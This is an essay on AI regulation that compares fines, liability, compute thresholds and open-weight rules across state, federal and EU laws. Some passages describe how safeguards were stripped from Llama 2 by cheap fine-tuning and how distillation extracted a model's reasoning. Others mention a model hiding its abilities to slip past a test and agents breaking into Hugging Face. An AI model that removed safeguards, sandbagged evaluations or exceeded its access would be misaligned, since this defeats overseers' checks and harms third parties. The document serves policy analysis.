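SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train a model for a first violation, and up to 30% for later ones. It applied mainly to models that cost over $100 million to train, and at that threshold the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. New York's June bill made those amounts flat limits, regardless of a model's cost. A first violation involving a model trained with $1 billion of computing could therefore have brought a fine of $100 million in California but only $10 million in New York.

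Both states later settled on a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. Legislators cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* notes that the fine depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could order much less.

Gluck, who compared the laws in January 2026, also listed injunctions among the New York Attorney General's remedies, but the act Hochul signed in March provides only for civil penalties. An injunction would have been useful even without a release ban, because a court that can order a company to follow its own framework can delay a release that violates it.

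The July FRONTIER Act would give federal courts that power. It would also count each day of a continuing violation as a separate violation, so a company that ignored a duty for 100 days could owe $100 million. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June discussion draft used a different penalty structure from the state laws.

Illinois follows the same pattern as the other two states, with its annual audit as one more duty that a large developer can break.

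China's April 2023 draft Measures would have allowed fines of up to 100,000 yuan, about $14,000. The final Measures dropped the fines and rely on warnings, orders to correct a problem and suspension of the service. For a large company, suspension is a much greater threat than a $14,000 fine.

### What a law punishes

Suppose a company finds that its new model can break into most hospital networks without human help. It releases the model with weak safeguards. Whether it pays depends on what the law punishes:

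- If the law punishes **false or missing reports**, the company pays nothing as long as it publishes the results on time.
- If the law punishes **broken promises**, the company pays only if its framework promised stronger safeguards.
- If the law punishes **forbidden or unapproved releases**, the company pays even if it was honest about the results and had promised nothing.
- If the law punishes **harm**, the company pays only if somebody attacks a hospital with the model and investigators trace the attack back to it.

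SB 53 and New York's current act punish bad reports and broken promises. Even if legislators raised SB 53's maximum fine to $1 billion, a company that had promised little and reported honestly would owe nothing. AEI considers it a strength that the state laws hold developers to their safety commitments. That is true for companies that made precise commitments, but a larger fine for breaking a promise also gives companies a stronger reason to promise less.

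What triggers a penalty also affects how likely a company is to get caught. Anyone can see that a company has released a model without approval, often within minutes. The state needs internal records or a witness to prove that a company skipped a test its framework required. Unapproved internal use is equally hard to detect, so approval requirements are easier to enforce for public releases.

Fines for unreported incidents can discourage a developer from looking for incidents. SB 53's reporting deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident. The deadlines in New York's act and the July FRONTIER Act can start earlier, when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A developer can't wait for certainty under that wording, but if it monitors its models badly, it may still have nothing to report. Auditors could reduce this problem by checking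 the monitoring itself.

Laws also differ on how much proof of intent the government needs. The European Commission can fine a company for a negligent breach, including incomplete or misleading answers to its questions. SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives forbids developers from "knowingly" making an inaccurate statement in the report that accompanies a new model, and knowledge is harder to prove than negligence. But the text also covers knowingly conveying a "false impression", so a company could break the rule with sentences that are all literally true.

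That wording might apply to the sentence on research speed that METR criticised in Anthropic's August risk report, but the rule covers only reports that developers publish with new or substantially modified models.

The July bill has a larger gap in its system of independent verification. A very large developer could owe up to $1 million a day for refusing to give a verification organisation access or for failing to respond to its recommendations, but it would owe nothing under that section if it responded on time that it planned to ignore them. The bill prohibits the organisation from knowingly misrepresenting its findings but sets no fine for doing so. The main punishment would be losing its licence.

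### When a fine is large enough

A company that only cares about money will obey a rule if the expected penalty is larger than what it gains by breaking the rule:

*chance of detection × penalty > gain from the violation*

Detection here includes proving the case, since a developer loses little from a suspicion that never reaches court. The economist Gary Becker made this reasoning about crime famous in 1968.

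Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day. At that rate, it took in $1 million, the maximum fine under SB 53, roughly every eight minutes.

Revenue overstates the gain from breaking a rule, though. A company that releases a model too early would otherwise have kept selling its older models, and serving customers costs money. Suppose a company with Anthropic's revenue has promised in its framework that a particular filter will be ready before release, but the filter needs another 30 days. If the new model would add 10% to revenue, and half of that would remain after costs, releasing it now without the filter would earn the company about $9.2 million a day, or $277 million over the 30 days.

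If the authorities have a one-in-four chance of finding and proving the violation, the fine must exceed four times the gain, or about $1.1 billion. The table assumes that they impose the maximum fine for a first violation lasting 30 days.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $250,000 |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | $30 million | $7.5 million |
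| EU AI Act | $2.04 billion | $510 million |

Only the EU's fine would deter this company, and only if the Commission treated the missing filter as a failure to reduce risk. SB 53's $1 million fine would not deter it even if the state caught every violation, because the fine would cancel out less than three hours of the extra profit. Restoring the $10 million maximum would raise that to about 26 hours.

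The EU figure is based on annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion, but the Commission calculates the maximum fine from turnover in the previous financial year. If the company's turnover was a tenth as large that year, the maximum falls to $204 million and the expected fine to $51 million, well below the gain. The fine therefore deters companies that grow very quickly less than a limit of 3% of current turnover would.

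### A percentage fine or a 30-day delay

Under an approval requirement, the regulator could make the company wait 30 days for the filter. In this example, the delay would cost the company the same $277 million, about a seventh of the largest EU fine. The delay would cost as much as the fine only if the new model added about 74% to revenue.

A stop order prevents a model's release, whereas a fine only gives the company a reason to avoid it. The regulator also doesn't need to estimate the company's profits, since the company loses more when a more valuable model is delayed. But the delay also affects customers who would have used the model safely, and a careful company loses as much as a careless one if both have to wait in the same queue.

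Taking existing products off the market is much harsher. If a regulator stopped all of the company's sales for 30 days, the company would lose more than $5.5 billion in revenue. A fine of 3% of a year's turnover equals about 11 days of sales. The Commission could therefore hurt a company more by withdrawing a model than by fining the company, depending on how many of the company's customers are in Europe.

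### What the arithmetic leaves out

These figures leave out some reasons for a company to obey the rules. A company that loses a court case may also lose business customers, employees and investors, and victims may use the court's finding in their own lawsuits against it. Many people also obey laws without calculating whether breaking them would be profitable, and a legal duty can help a company's safety staff win an argument for delaying deployment.

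Older laws can also add much larger penalties. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the state's unfair competition law, which caps penalties at $2,500 per violation. But courts can count each person a company misled as a violation, so misleading 400 customers could match SB 53's maximum for one violation, and misleading a million could bring the total to $2.5 billion.

The formula omits other factors that make fines weaker. Governments rarely get the maximum. A company racing to be first may value an early release at far more than a month's profit, for instance because the new model would help it build the next one. Paying the Commission $2 billion would also not bring back anyone the model had helped to kill, yet the formula counts a fine as if it repaired the damage.

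### Making a company obey a stop order

A stop order also needs a penalty, since a company might keep selling the model. The July FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10 million a day equals about 78 minutes of Anthropic's revenue. It is just above the $9.2 million a day that the company in the example would earn from its new model. If the order covered models that brought in half of the company's revenue, with the same profit margin, the company would earn about $46 million a day by continuing to sell them.

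The other penalties therefore matter more. Anyone who wilfully defies the order, or directs somebody else to do so, could go to prison for up to ten years, and a company cannot pay to spare an executive that sentence. A court would have to enforce the order if the Attorney General showed that somebody had violated it or was about to, without the usual proof of irreparable harm.

The order would also normally cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the company's affiliates and anyone who knew about the order and helped to evade it. That could include a cloud provider that kept running the model.

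Strong penalties also make a mistaken order hard to resist. Under the July text, a developer could not contest a fine by arguing that the final order behind it was invalid. It would have to challenge the order separately in federal court in Washington, and keep obeying it unless a judge suspended it. Anthropic obeyed the Commerce Department's letter in June 2026 despite the doubts about the letter's legal basis. Wilful violations of export law carry prison terms of up to 20 years, so few executives would keep selling a product to test whether an order was legal.

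The European Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for ignoring a withdrawal order. For a company that makes a fifth of its sales in the EU, the maximum fine equals about 55 days of EU sales. If the company kept its model on the market for longer than that, it might profit from ignoring the order unless the Commission acted again.

The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have described civil penalties and an emergency power, which Jacobs said would apply when a model poses "a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs). Hashim and colleagues describe a broader power to block releases, so the Act's final text will need to specify whether the danger must be immediate.

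### Paying for the harm afterwards

Fines go to the state, whereas under liability rules a company compensates the people it harms, and the prospect of paying may make it more careful. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when liability works better than safety rules that apply in advance. Liability has an advantage when a company understands its risks better than a regulator does, and it saves money because courts act only after somebody is hurt. Safety rules are stronger when a company might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay for all the harm it causes.

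A company cannot pay more than it owns, so it has little financial reason to prevent damage beyond that amount. Suppose a developer has assets of $50 billion and a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $500 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $50 million. A $200 million safeguard that removes the risk would be worth buying for society, but not for the developer. If victims had only a 50% chance of proving which model was responsible, the expected payment would fall to $25 million.

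Both problems Shavell identified are severe for AI catastrophes, which could cost more than any company owns and be hard to trace to one model. But developers also know much more about their models than governments do, which is an argument for liability. Shavell thought society usually needs both rules, to set a minimum, and liability, to encourage companies to do more when the rules don't cover a danger.

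Liability works better for smaller accidents, because developers can afford to pay for the damage. The SAFE draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Read literally, it would not require victims to prove that the developer was careless. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for example, Hugging Face would have to show that the agents caused its losses, but not that OpenAI had tested them badly. OpenAI could easily afford to clean up after such an attack.

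The rule seems less suited to misuse. If a user asks a model to write malware and then attacks a company with it, the user intended the harm and the model followed the request. The draft's description leaves unclear whether the developer's failure to block the request would count as an unintended action by the model.

Representative Trahan has drafted a separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, to clarify developers' liability when their agents cause harm. The act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The Senate draft from September would create a duty of care for AI companies while overriding state AI laws (Stan). How much that duty would help victims depends on whether they could sue over it themselves. Under New York's RAISE Act, only the state can sue.

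In an earlier comparison, Gluck listed New York's June 2025 release ban under "Strict Liability". The label fits in that the ban did not mention carelessness, but a company that broke it would have paid a fine to the state, not compensation to victims.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a plan that relies on liability as a backstop. CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it, and a developer could release the model if CAISI missed its deadline. Developers would remain liable for severe harms, and following the process would not fully protect them. The institute called liability the hardest part of the plan to define. Liability might fail when it is most needed because, by Shavell's argument, a developer that expects a catastrophe to bankrupt it has little more to lose.

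Under the July FRONTIER Act, licensed verification organisations would be almost immune from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence that the organisation's wilful misconduct caused it. This makes some sense because a small testing firm could not pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the threat of a lawsuit might keep good firms out of the business. But firms would have less to lose from a careless assessment, so the government would have to be willing to revoke their licences.

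Supporters of liability have two main answers to the problem of limited assets. One, which law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024, is for courts to award extra damages when a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have become a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk while it still had the money. But courts would have to guess how close the disaster had been, and the first serious accident might be the catastrophe itself.

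The other answer is compulsory insurance. American nuclear power companies already have to buy private cover and, after a major accident, contribute to a shared fund. An insurer that might owe billions has reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge more for weak ones. But insurers set prices from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe they could learn from. They might set premiums almost at random or refuse to cover the worst risks. If the law required cover before release, their refusal would keep a model off the market, as a regulator's would.

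## Effects on small developers and on open-weight release

A $1 million fine would barely affect Anthropic but might bankrupt a start-up, as might the cost of obeying the law. Legislators have tried to spare small companies by reserving the heaviest duties for expensive models or rich developers. This approach fails if a small company can build a dangerous model cheaply. It also doesn't settle how to treat developers who publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

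### Who the laws cover

The laws and bills measure size by the computing power used to develop a model, the cost of that computing, and the developer's revenue and AI spending.

| Law or bill | What brings a developer in | Who has the heaviest duties | What smaller developers owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | A model trained with over 10^26 operations, at a computing cost of over $100 million | Every developer of such a model | Almost nothing |
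| RAISE Act, June 2025 | Over $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Every such developer | Nothing |
| SB 53 and the current New York and Illinois laws | A model trained with over 10^26 operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A basic report on each new model, and incident reports |
| EU AI Act | A model trained with over 10^25 operations, or one the Commission designates | Every developer of such a model | Documentation for less powerful general-purpose models |
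| FRONTIER Act (July) | A model trained with over 10^26 operations | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending: a framework and an audit. Below that: model and incident reports |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | A model above a computing threshold | Every developer of such a model | Nothing |

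A hypothetical start-up spends $150 million on computing to train one model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Over three years it has earned $60 million and spent $800 million on AI. SB 1047, New York's June 2025 bill and the EU's AI Act would treat it like the largest companies. So would the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, which makes testing mandatory for any developer above the threshold, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Under SB 53 or the July FRONTIER Act, the start-up would owe only model reports and incident reports. If it spent another $200 million, it would enter the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Once the law was in full operation, it would then have 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor.

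The basic report may contain little about risk. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires it to cover any risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework, but developers in the lowest tier do not need a framework.

A large company cannot avoid the requirements by moving its model to a small subsidiary, because both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act count affiliates' revenue. SB 53 uses revenue from the previous calendar year, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the California code, while the federal bill would recalculate a company's status every month. The New York State Senate's 2025 bill exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research, regardless of how much they spent.

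The June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from even the basic duties, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. In July the sponsors applied those duties to every frontier developer and reserved the most demanding review for the largest.

King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who supports the bill, points out a gap in its top tier. A company must pass both the revenue and the spending thresholds to count as "very large", so a research company could spend far more than $10 billion before it sold anything and never have to hire a verification organisation. Some companies do have a lot of money and few products. *Congress moves at tech pace* mentions Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that investors had valued at $32 billion and whose website had about 320 words. King would apply the top tier to any company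 that passes either threshold, which would close the gap without affecting ordinary start-ups.

### What compliance costs

Published estimates of these costs are scarce, and the most useful ones come from related rules.

Disclosure appears to cost developers little. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to implement Biden's reporting order. It estimated that the quarterly reports would take all companies combined 5,000 hours a year, and it expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each a year, or $67,000 at $200 an hour. The department never finalised the rule, so nobody could compare the estimate with actual costs.

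The European Commission estimated in 2021 that meeting the requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as hiring software, would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of a typical system worth €170,000. Outside verification would add another €3,000 to €7,500, bringing the total to 5% to 9% of the system's value. These figures are a poor guide to costs for frontier models, because checking hiring software does not involve searching for unknown abilities.

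The best evidence on how audit costs vary with company size comes from finance. After a 2002 law tightened audits of American public companies, the Government Accountability Office reported in 2006 that the smallest companies, worth $75 million or less, paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue. That was about nine times as much relative to revenue as companies worth over $1 billion, which paid $0.13.

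Prices for dangerous-capability tests are harder to find. METR and Britain's AI Security Institute are not businesses, so their work has no market price. Specialist time is probably the main expense, especially for biology, where a serious test may involve novices attempting laboratory tasks over several weeks.

The table shows how an assumed compliance cost of $5 million a year and a 60-day wait for approval of a new model would affect two developers. The $5 million covers a framework, a model report, an outside audit and a set of tests.

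| | Small developer | Large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $40 million | $40 billion |
| Compliance cost | $5 million (12.5% of revenue) | $5 million (0.0125%) |
| Cost of a 60-day wait | $30 million (75%) | $400 million (1%) |

The small developer spends $15 million a month on staff and computing, so it needs $30 million to survive until it can sell its new model. The large developer loses $400 million of profit on its new model but keeps selling its old ones. Some of the small developer's $30 million would pay for useful work on its next model, but investors would still have to provide the money.

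In practice, the large company would spend more than $5 million on compliance because it releases more models, but not a thousand times more. A government could solve most of the cost problem by paying for small companies' tests. Delays are harder to fix, because money shortens the queue only if the regulator spends it on more reviewers.

### Whether regulation protects the biggest companies

Critics of licensing have long suspected that the leading companies want it to keep out competitors. OpenAI advocated licensing in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, and Kapoor and Narayanan warned that year that licences would favour companies like OpenAI. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, made the related claim in his draft of a model federal law that a "patchwork" of state rules impedes competition, "particularly for startups and open-source communities".

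Supporters of the bills reply that the thresholds exempt nearly all developers. Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican who co-sponsored the July FRONTIER Act, said it would cover only "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). King also observes that most AI companies would have no duties under the act.

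That reply is convincing for disclosure and audits. A company that can spend $100 million on one training run can afford another $5 million to comply, and the cost of computing keeps out far more competitors than the cost of compliance does. If regulation mainly protected incumbents, as the critics claim, OpenAI should also have welcomed SB 1047, but it opposed the bill.

The critics have a better case against approval. A delayed release can hurt a company with one product much more than a company with ten, even if the regulator treats them equally. The regulator may also favor large companies, which can keep staff in Washington and get to know the officials who review their models. Large companies may also help write the tests, as Anthropic promised to do for later models when the Commerce Department lifted its export controls in June 2026. A start-up whose safety methods differ from Anthropic's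 might then have trouble passing a test that Anthropic helped design.

Published standards, deadlines and a right of appeal would reduce these advantages. Exempting small developers from approval would eliminate the advantages, but this assumes that small developers cannot build dangerous models.

### Capable models below the threshold

DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, shows how weak that assumption can be. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that R1 matched a score which the best public closed model had first reached 130 days earlier. DeepSeek reported that the model underneath R1 used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. Researchers usually estimate training compute at six operations per parameter per token:

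*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations*

That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the EU's. R1's additional training would have had to be enormous to bring it near 10^26. A model about four months behind the leaders would therefore have fallen below every computing threshold in the table above.

R1 was not a catastrophic danger, but a later model could reach a dangerous level in the same way. If developers cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 3 × 10^26 operations today would need 10^26 next year and fall below the American threshold soon afterwards. By then many more companies could afford to train it, and fewer of them would have safety teams.

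Distillation makes the problem worse, because laws that count only a developer's own computing operations ignore those used to train the stronger model it copied. Of the state bills, only New York's June 2025 version tried to address this. Companies have also tried to stop distillation themselves. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic reported industrial-scale attempts to distil its Claude models. In response, it stopped users from editing conversation records, because such edits had let them extract the model's reasoning.

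The July FRONTIER Act would make it difficult for officials to adapt the thresholds to more efficient training. The Under Secretary would have to consider efficiency improvements when reviewing the thresholds every two years, but could only raise them, and more efficient training is usually a reason to lower a computing threshold. King would let the threshold move in both directions. He would also cover any model that scores highly enough on tests of dangerous abilities, however little computing it used.

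A trigger based on ability is more accurate, but someone has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it. A small company could afford to run an automated set of questions as a first screen, and only models that did well on it would need specialist testing. This screen would miss a model that hid its abilities, so it would work best alongside the computing threshold.

### Why open weights sharpen the choice

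A company that hosts its own model can ban a user, repair a filter or switch the model off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If Anthropic had published the model's weights on launch day, copies on other people's computers would have kept working and remained vulnerable to the jailbreak.

Open release weakens every safeguard that depends on acting after release. The developer cannot see how people use the model, so it has few incidents to report. A court can fine the developer but cannot retrieve the model's files. Officials could tell websites and cloud providers to stop offering the model. This would have some effect because the biggest open models have around a trillion parameters and need expensive servers, but a determined group could rent those servers abroad.

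This is a strong argument for testing open models before release, and it is also why their developers fear such tests more than other companies do. If a closed model fails, its developer can add better filters and resubmit it, but filters do little when users control the software.

Removing safeguards from an open model can be very cheap. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish took Llama 2-Chat, Meta's family of open models, and trained it further on examples of harmful requests and compliant answers, using one graphics processor and less than $200. The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, then refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests on one of their tests and kept its general abilities.

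A fair test of an open model has to assume that somebody will remove its safeguards. Suppose a model could guide a novice through growing a pathogen, but its filters block 99% of requests for help. A regulator might approve it as a hosted service but refuse to let the developer publish the weights, because someone would soon remove the filters.

Developers may be able to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts about dangerous biology from the training data for several small models. The models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, even after 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so filtering would not stop an attacker who already had the right papers. It also suits biology better than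 hacking, because a model that is good at finding and fixing software flaws already has most of the skills needed to exploit them.

A release condition could still allow some open release. Developers could publish models whose abilities were acceptable even without safeguards. They could not publish the most capable models, and the number of models they could not publish would grow as models improved, unless society's defences improved too. A regulator could also treat publishing the weights as a second release. The developer would first host the model for some months, study how people misused it, and publish the weights only if the results were reassuring.

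### Who answers for a modified version

When people other than the developer can modify a model, the law has to decide who is responsible for the modified version. Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Otherwise, the original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over the modified version.

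If someone stripped out a model's safeguards for $200, the original developer would therefore have faced the questions. This is defensible because the developer can predict such cheap changes and decide not to publish the weights. But it would have made publishing a dangerous model's weights very risky for the developer, and supporters of open release objected to that.

Under the New York State Senate's 2025 bill, responsibility for a model passed to another party only if the developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in the model to that party. A company that publishes weights under an open licence normally keeps its copyright, so it would have stayed responsible.

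SB 53 has no special rules for open models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so it requires a transparency report, and a large developer must follow any commitments in its framework about open release. The law requires frameworks to explain how companies protect unreleased weights from theft, but it does not prohibit companies from releasing those weights. Someone who downloads the model and fine-tunes it with little computing would probably have no obligations under the law, because a developer counts as a frontier developer only if its own computing use passes the threshold.

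The EU excuses open-source developers from some of the AI Act's paperwork unless their model poses systemic risk. Developers of the most capable open models therefore have the same four duties as developers of comparable closed models. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model is generally responsible for the new version if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Removing safeguards takes far less compute. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw an open model, but copies that people had already downloaded would remain.

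Under the July FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model could require a new transparency report. A verification organisation would have reason to object before publication, to protect its licence, but the developer could ignore the objection. The emergency power would be useful only if the Commerce Secretary acted before the weights were published.

According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act would both let the government block the release of an advanced model. If those powers cover publishing weights, the two proposals are the only federal ones that fit the problem well. They would also give officials the most control over whether American companies could publish advanced open models.

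### The White House exemption

By contrast, the Trump administration's voluntary testing framework of August 2026 does not apply to open-weight models, according to three people who spoke to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described an exemption for models made by American companies. Guancha, a Chinese news site, relayed a Bloomberg report that Chinese open models were exempt too.

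The administration thus asked to see closed models, which it could later have withdrawn, and exempted open-weight models, which it could not. The policy makes more sense as part of the June order's plan to give defenders a head start. As long as open models trail closed ones, officials and software companies can learn about each new hacking ability from a closed model first. Chinese developers would also have had little reason to volunteer for testing by American intelligence agencies.

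That reasoning fails once an open model leads in a dangerous capability. The White House may have foreseen this, since Xinhua reported that open models exempt at first might need a review later if their capabilities increased sharply. But by the time the public sees such an increase, people will already have downloaded the weights.

The industry was divided over the issue, though less than it first seemed. According to Guancha, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models, which most of the American technology industry opposed. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and 22 other companies and organisations signed a letter supporting open weights and asking policymakers not to restrict them too early. Google, xAI and Anthropic did not sign. However, SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI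 models* (2026) reported that Anthropic also opposes banning open models outright.

### The case for openness

Open models let people make and use tools that no company would sell them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives several examples. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a small model that runs on a phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and published its weights, data and code.

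None of these projects needs a frontier model, so a well-designed threshold would not affect them. The benefits of the most capable open models are more commercial. Companies can run them on their own machines, keep their data private and pay much less. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model trailed the closed leader by only three points on a widely used index and cost 60% as much. The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar pattern over time, in which the best closed models make new and more valuable tasks possible and open models then make those tasks much cheaper.

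Openness also lets outside researchers study a model's internal workings and repeat one another's experiments, but they learn less about how the developer made the model. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the full information about training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A disclosure law could therefore provide information about an open model that its weights do not.

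Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues made the best-known argument against special restrictions on open models in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023). They said policymakers should look at marginal risk, meaning the danger an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools. In a longer paper the following year, they proposed that researchers measure this by identifying a specific threat, establishing the existing risk and defences, and then showing how much risk an open model adds and how easily society could respond. They reviewed studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, and found that most had not done enough to show any marginal risk.

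They also warned that seemingly neutral rules can burden open-weight developers most. If a law makes developers liable for what later users do, a company that hosts its model can reduce its liability by monitoring customers, but a company that has published its weights cannot.

Marginal risk is a sensible test, and SB 53 uses a version of it, but the result depends on what a model is compared with. Suppose each new open model makes an attack 10% easier than the last. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor might approve ten in a row, although together they would make the attack about 2.6 times as easy. Comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date would avoid this problem.

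The risk an open model adds also depends on whether the alternative is a closed model that someone monitors. Even if both models have the same knowledge, the closed one can refuse a request and its developer can report the user, and an open release removes those checks.

The evidence has also changed since 2023. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, a Chinese open model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the victim. Programmers often publish a fix in the source code before users receive the update, which gives attackers a chance to work out the flaw. A skilled person could have written the attacks without AI, so the marginal risk lies in the lower price and greater speed. Browser makers can respond by shortening the time between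 a fix and an update. Nobody can build up people's immunity to a disease as quickly, which is a reason to be stricter about biology than about hacking.

### Three months behind

The best open models now come from China and trail the best public closed models by about three months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open models with a score of 337 on an index of general ability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which a closed model had first reached 177 days earlier.

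Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026, using its own index. Mozilla estimated 4.4 months from the length of the software tasks that models could complete. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model, deliberately or not, on questions like those in a public test, so the private tests probably measure ability better.

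None of these figures measures how far open models trail closed ones in capabilities related to biological weapons or other severe dangers. They also compare open models with publicly available closed ones, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. A regulator that examined a closed model during development would therefore have more than three months' notice of what open models might soon do.

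Suppose a closed American model gains a dangerous ability and goes on sale on 1 January, with strong filters required by the government. If open models still lagged behind closed ones by as much as they did in December 2026, a Chinese developer would release a model with the same ability, and weights anyone could download, on about 4 April. An American open model would follow in late June. A rule that only stopped American companies from publishing weights would not delay the public's access, because the Chinese model would already be available.

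Rules for closed models would give governments more time. The filters would protect people from January to April, and governments could use those three months to patch software or tell DNA manufacturers which orders to check. If Chinese developers rely on distillation, holding back the American model would delay their copy too. Nobody knows how long that delay would be, since they might reach the same level through their own research.

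Governments can also put pressure on companies that use foreign models. Zhou reported in October that the United States had not banned Chinese open models or placed their developers on its export blacklist. It was relying on technical defences against distillation, limits on government purchases and support for American competitors. These measures can keep a Chinese model out of government offices, but they don't stop criminals from using it. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asked whether a full ban could work and how it would affect countries that want AI under their own control. A ban on American open models would leave those countries to choose between renting a closed American model and downloading a Chinese one.

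The most useful rule for limiting the spread of dangerous abilities through open weights would be one that China also applied. China's filing test hardly covers weapons or hacking, and it does not apply to a developer that only publishes weights for use abroad. If the Chinese government added those dangers to the test and extended it to published weights, that would slow the spread more than an American ban on open release would.
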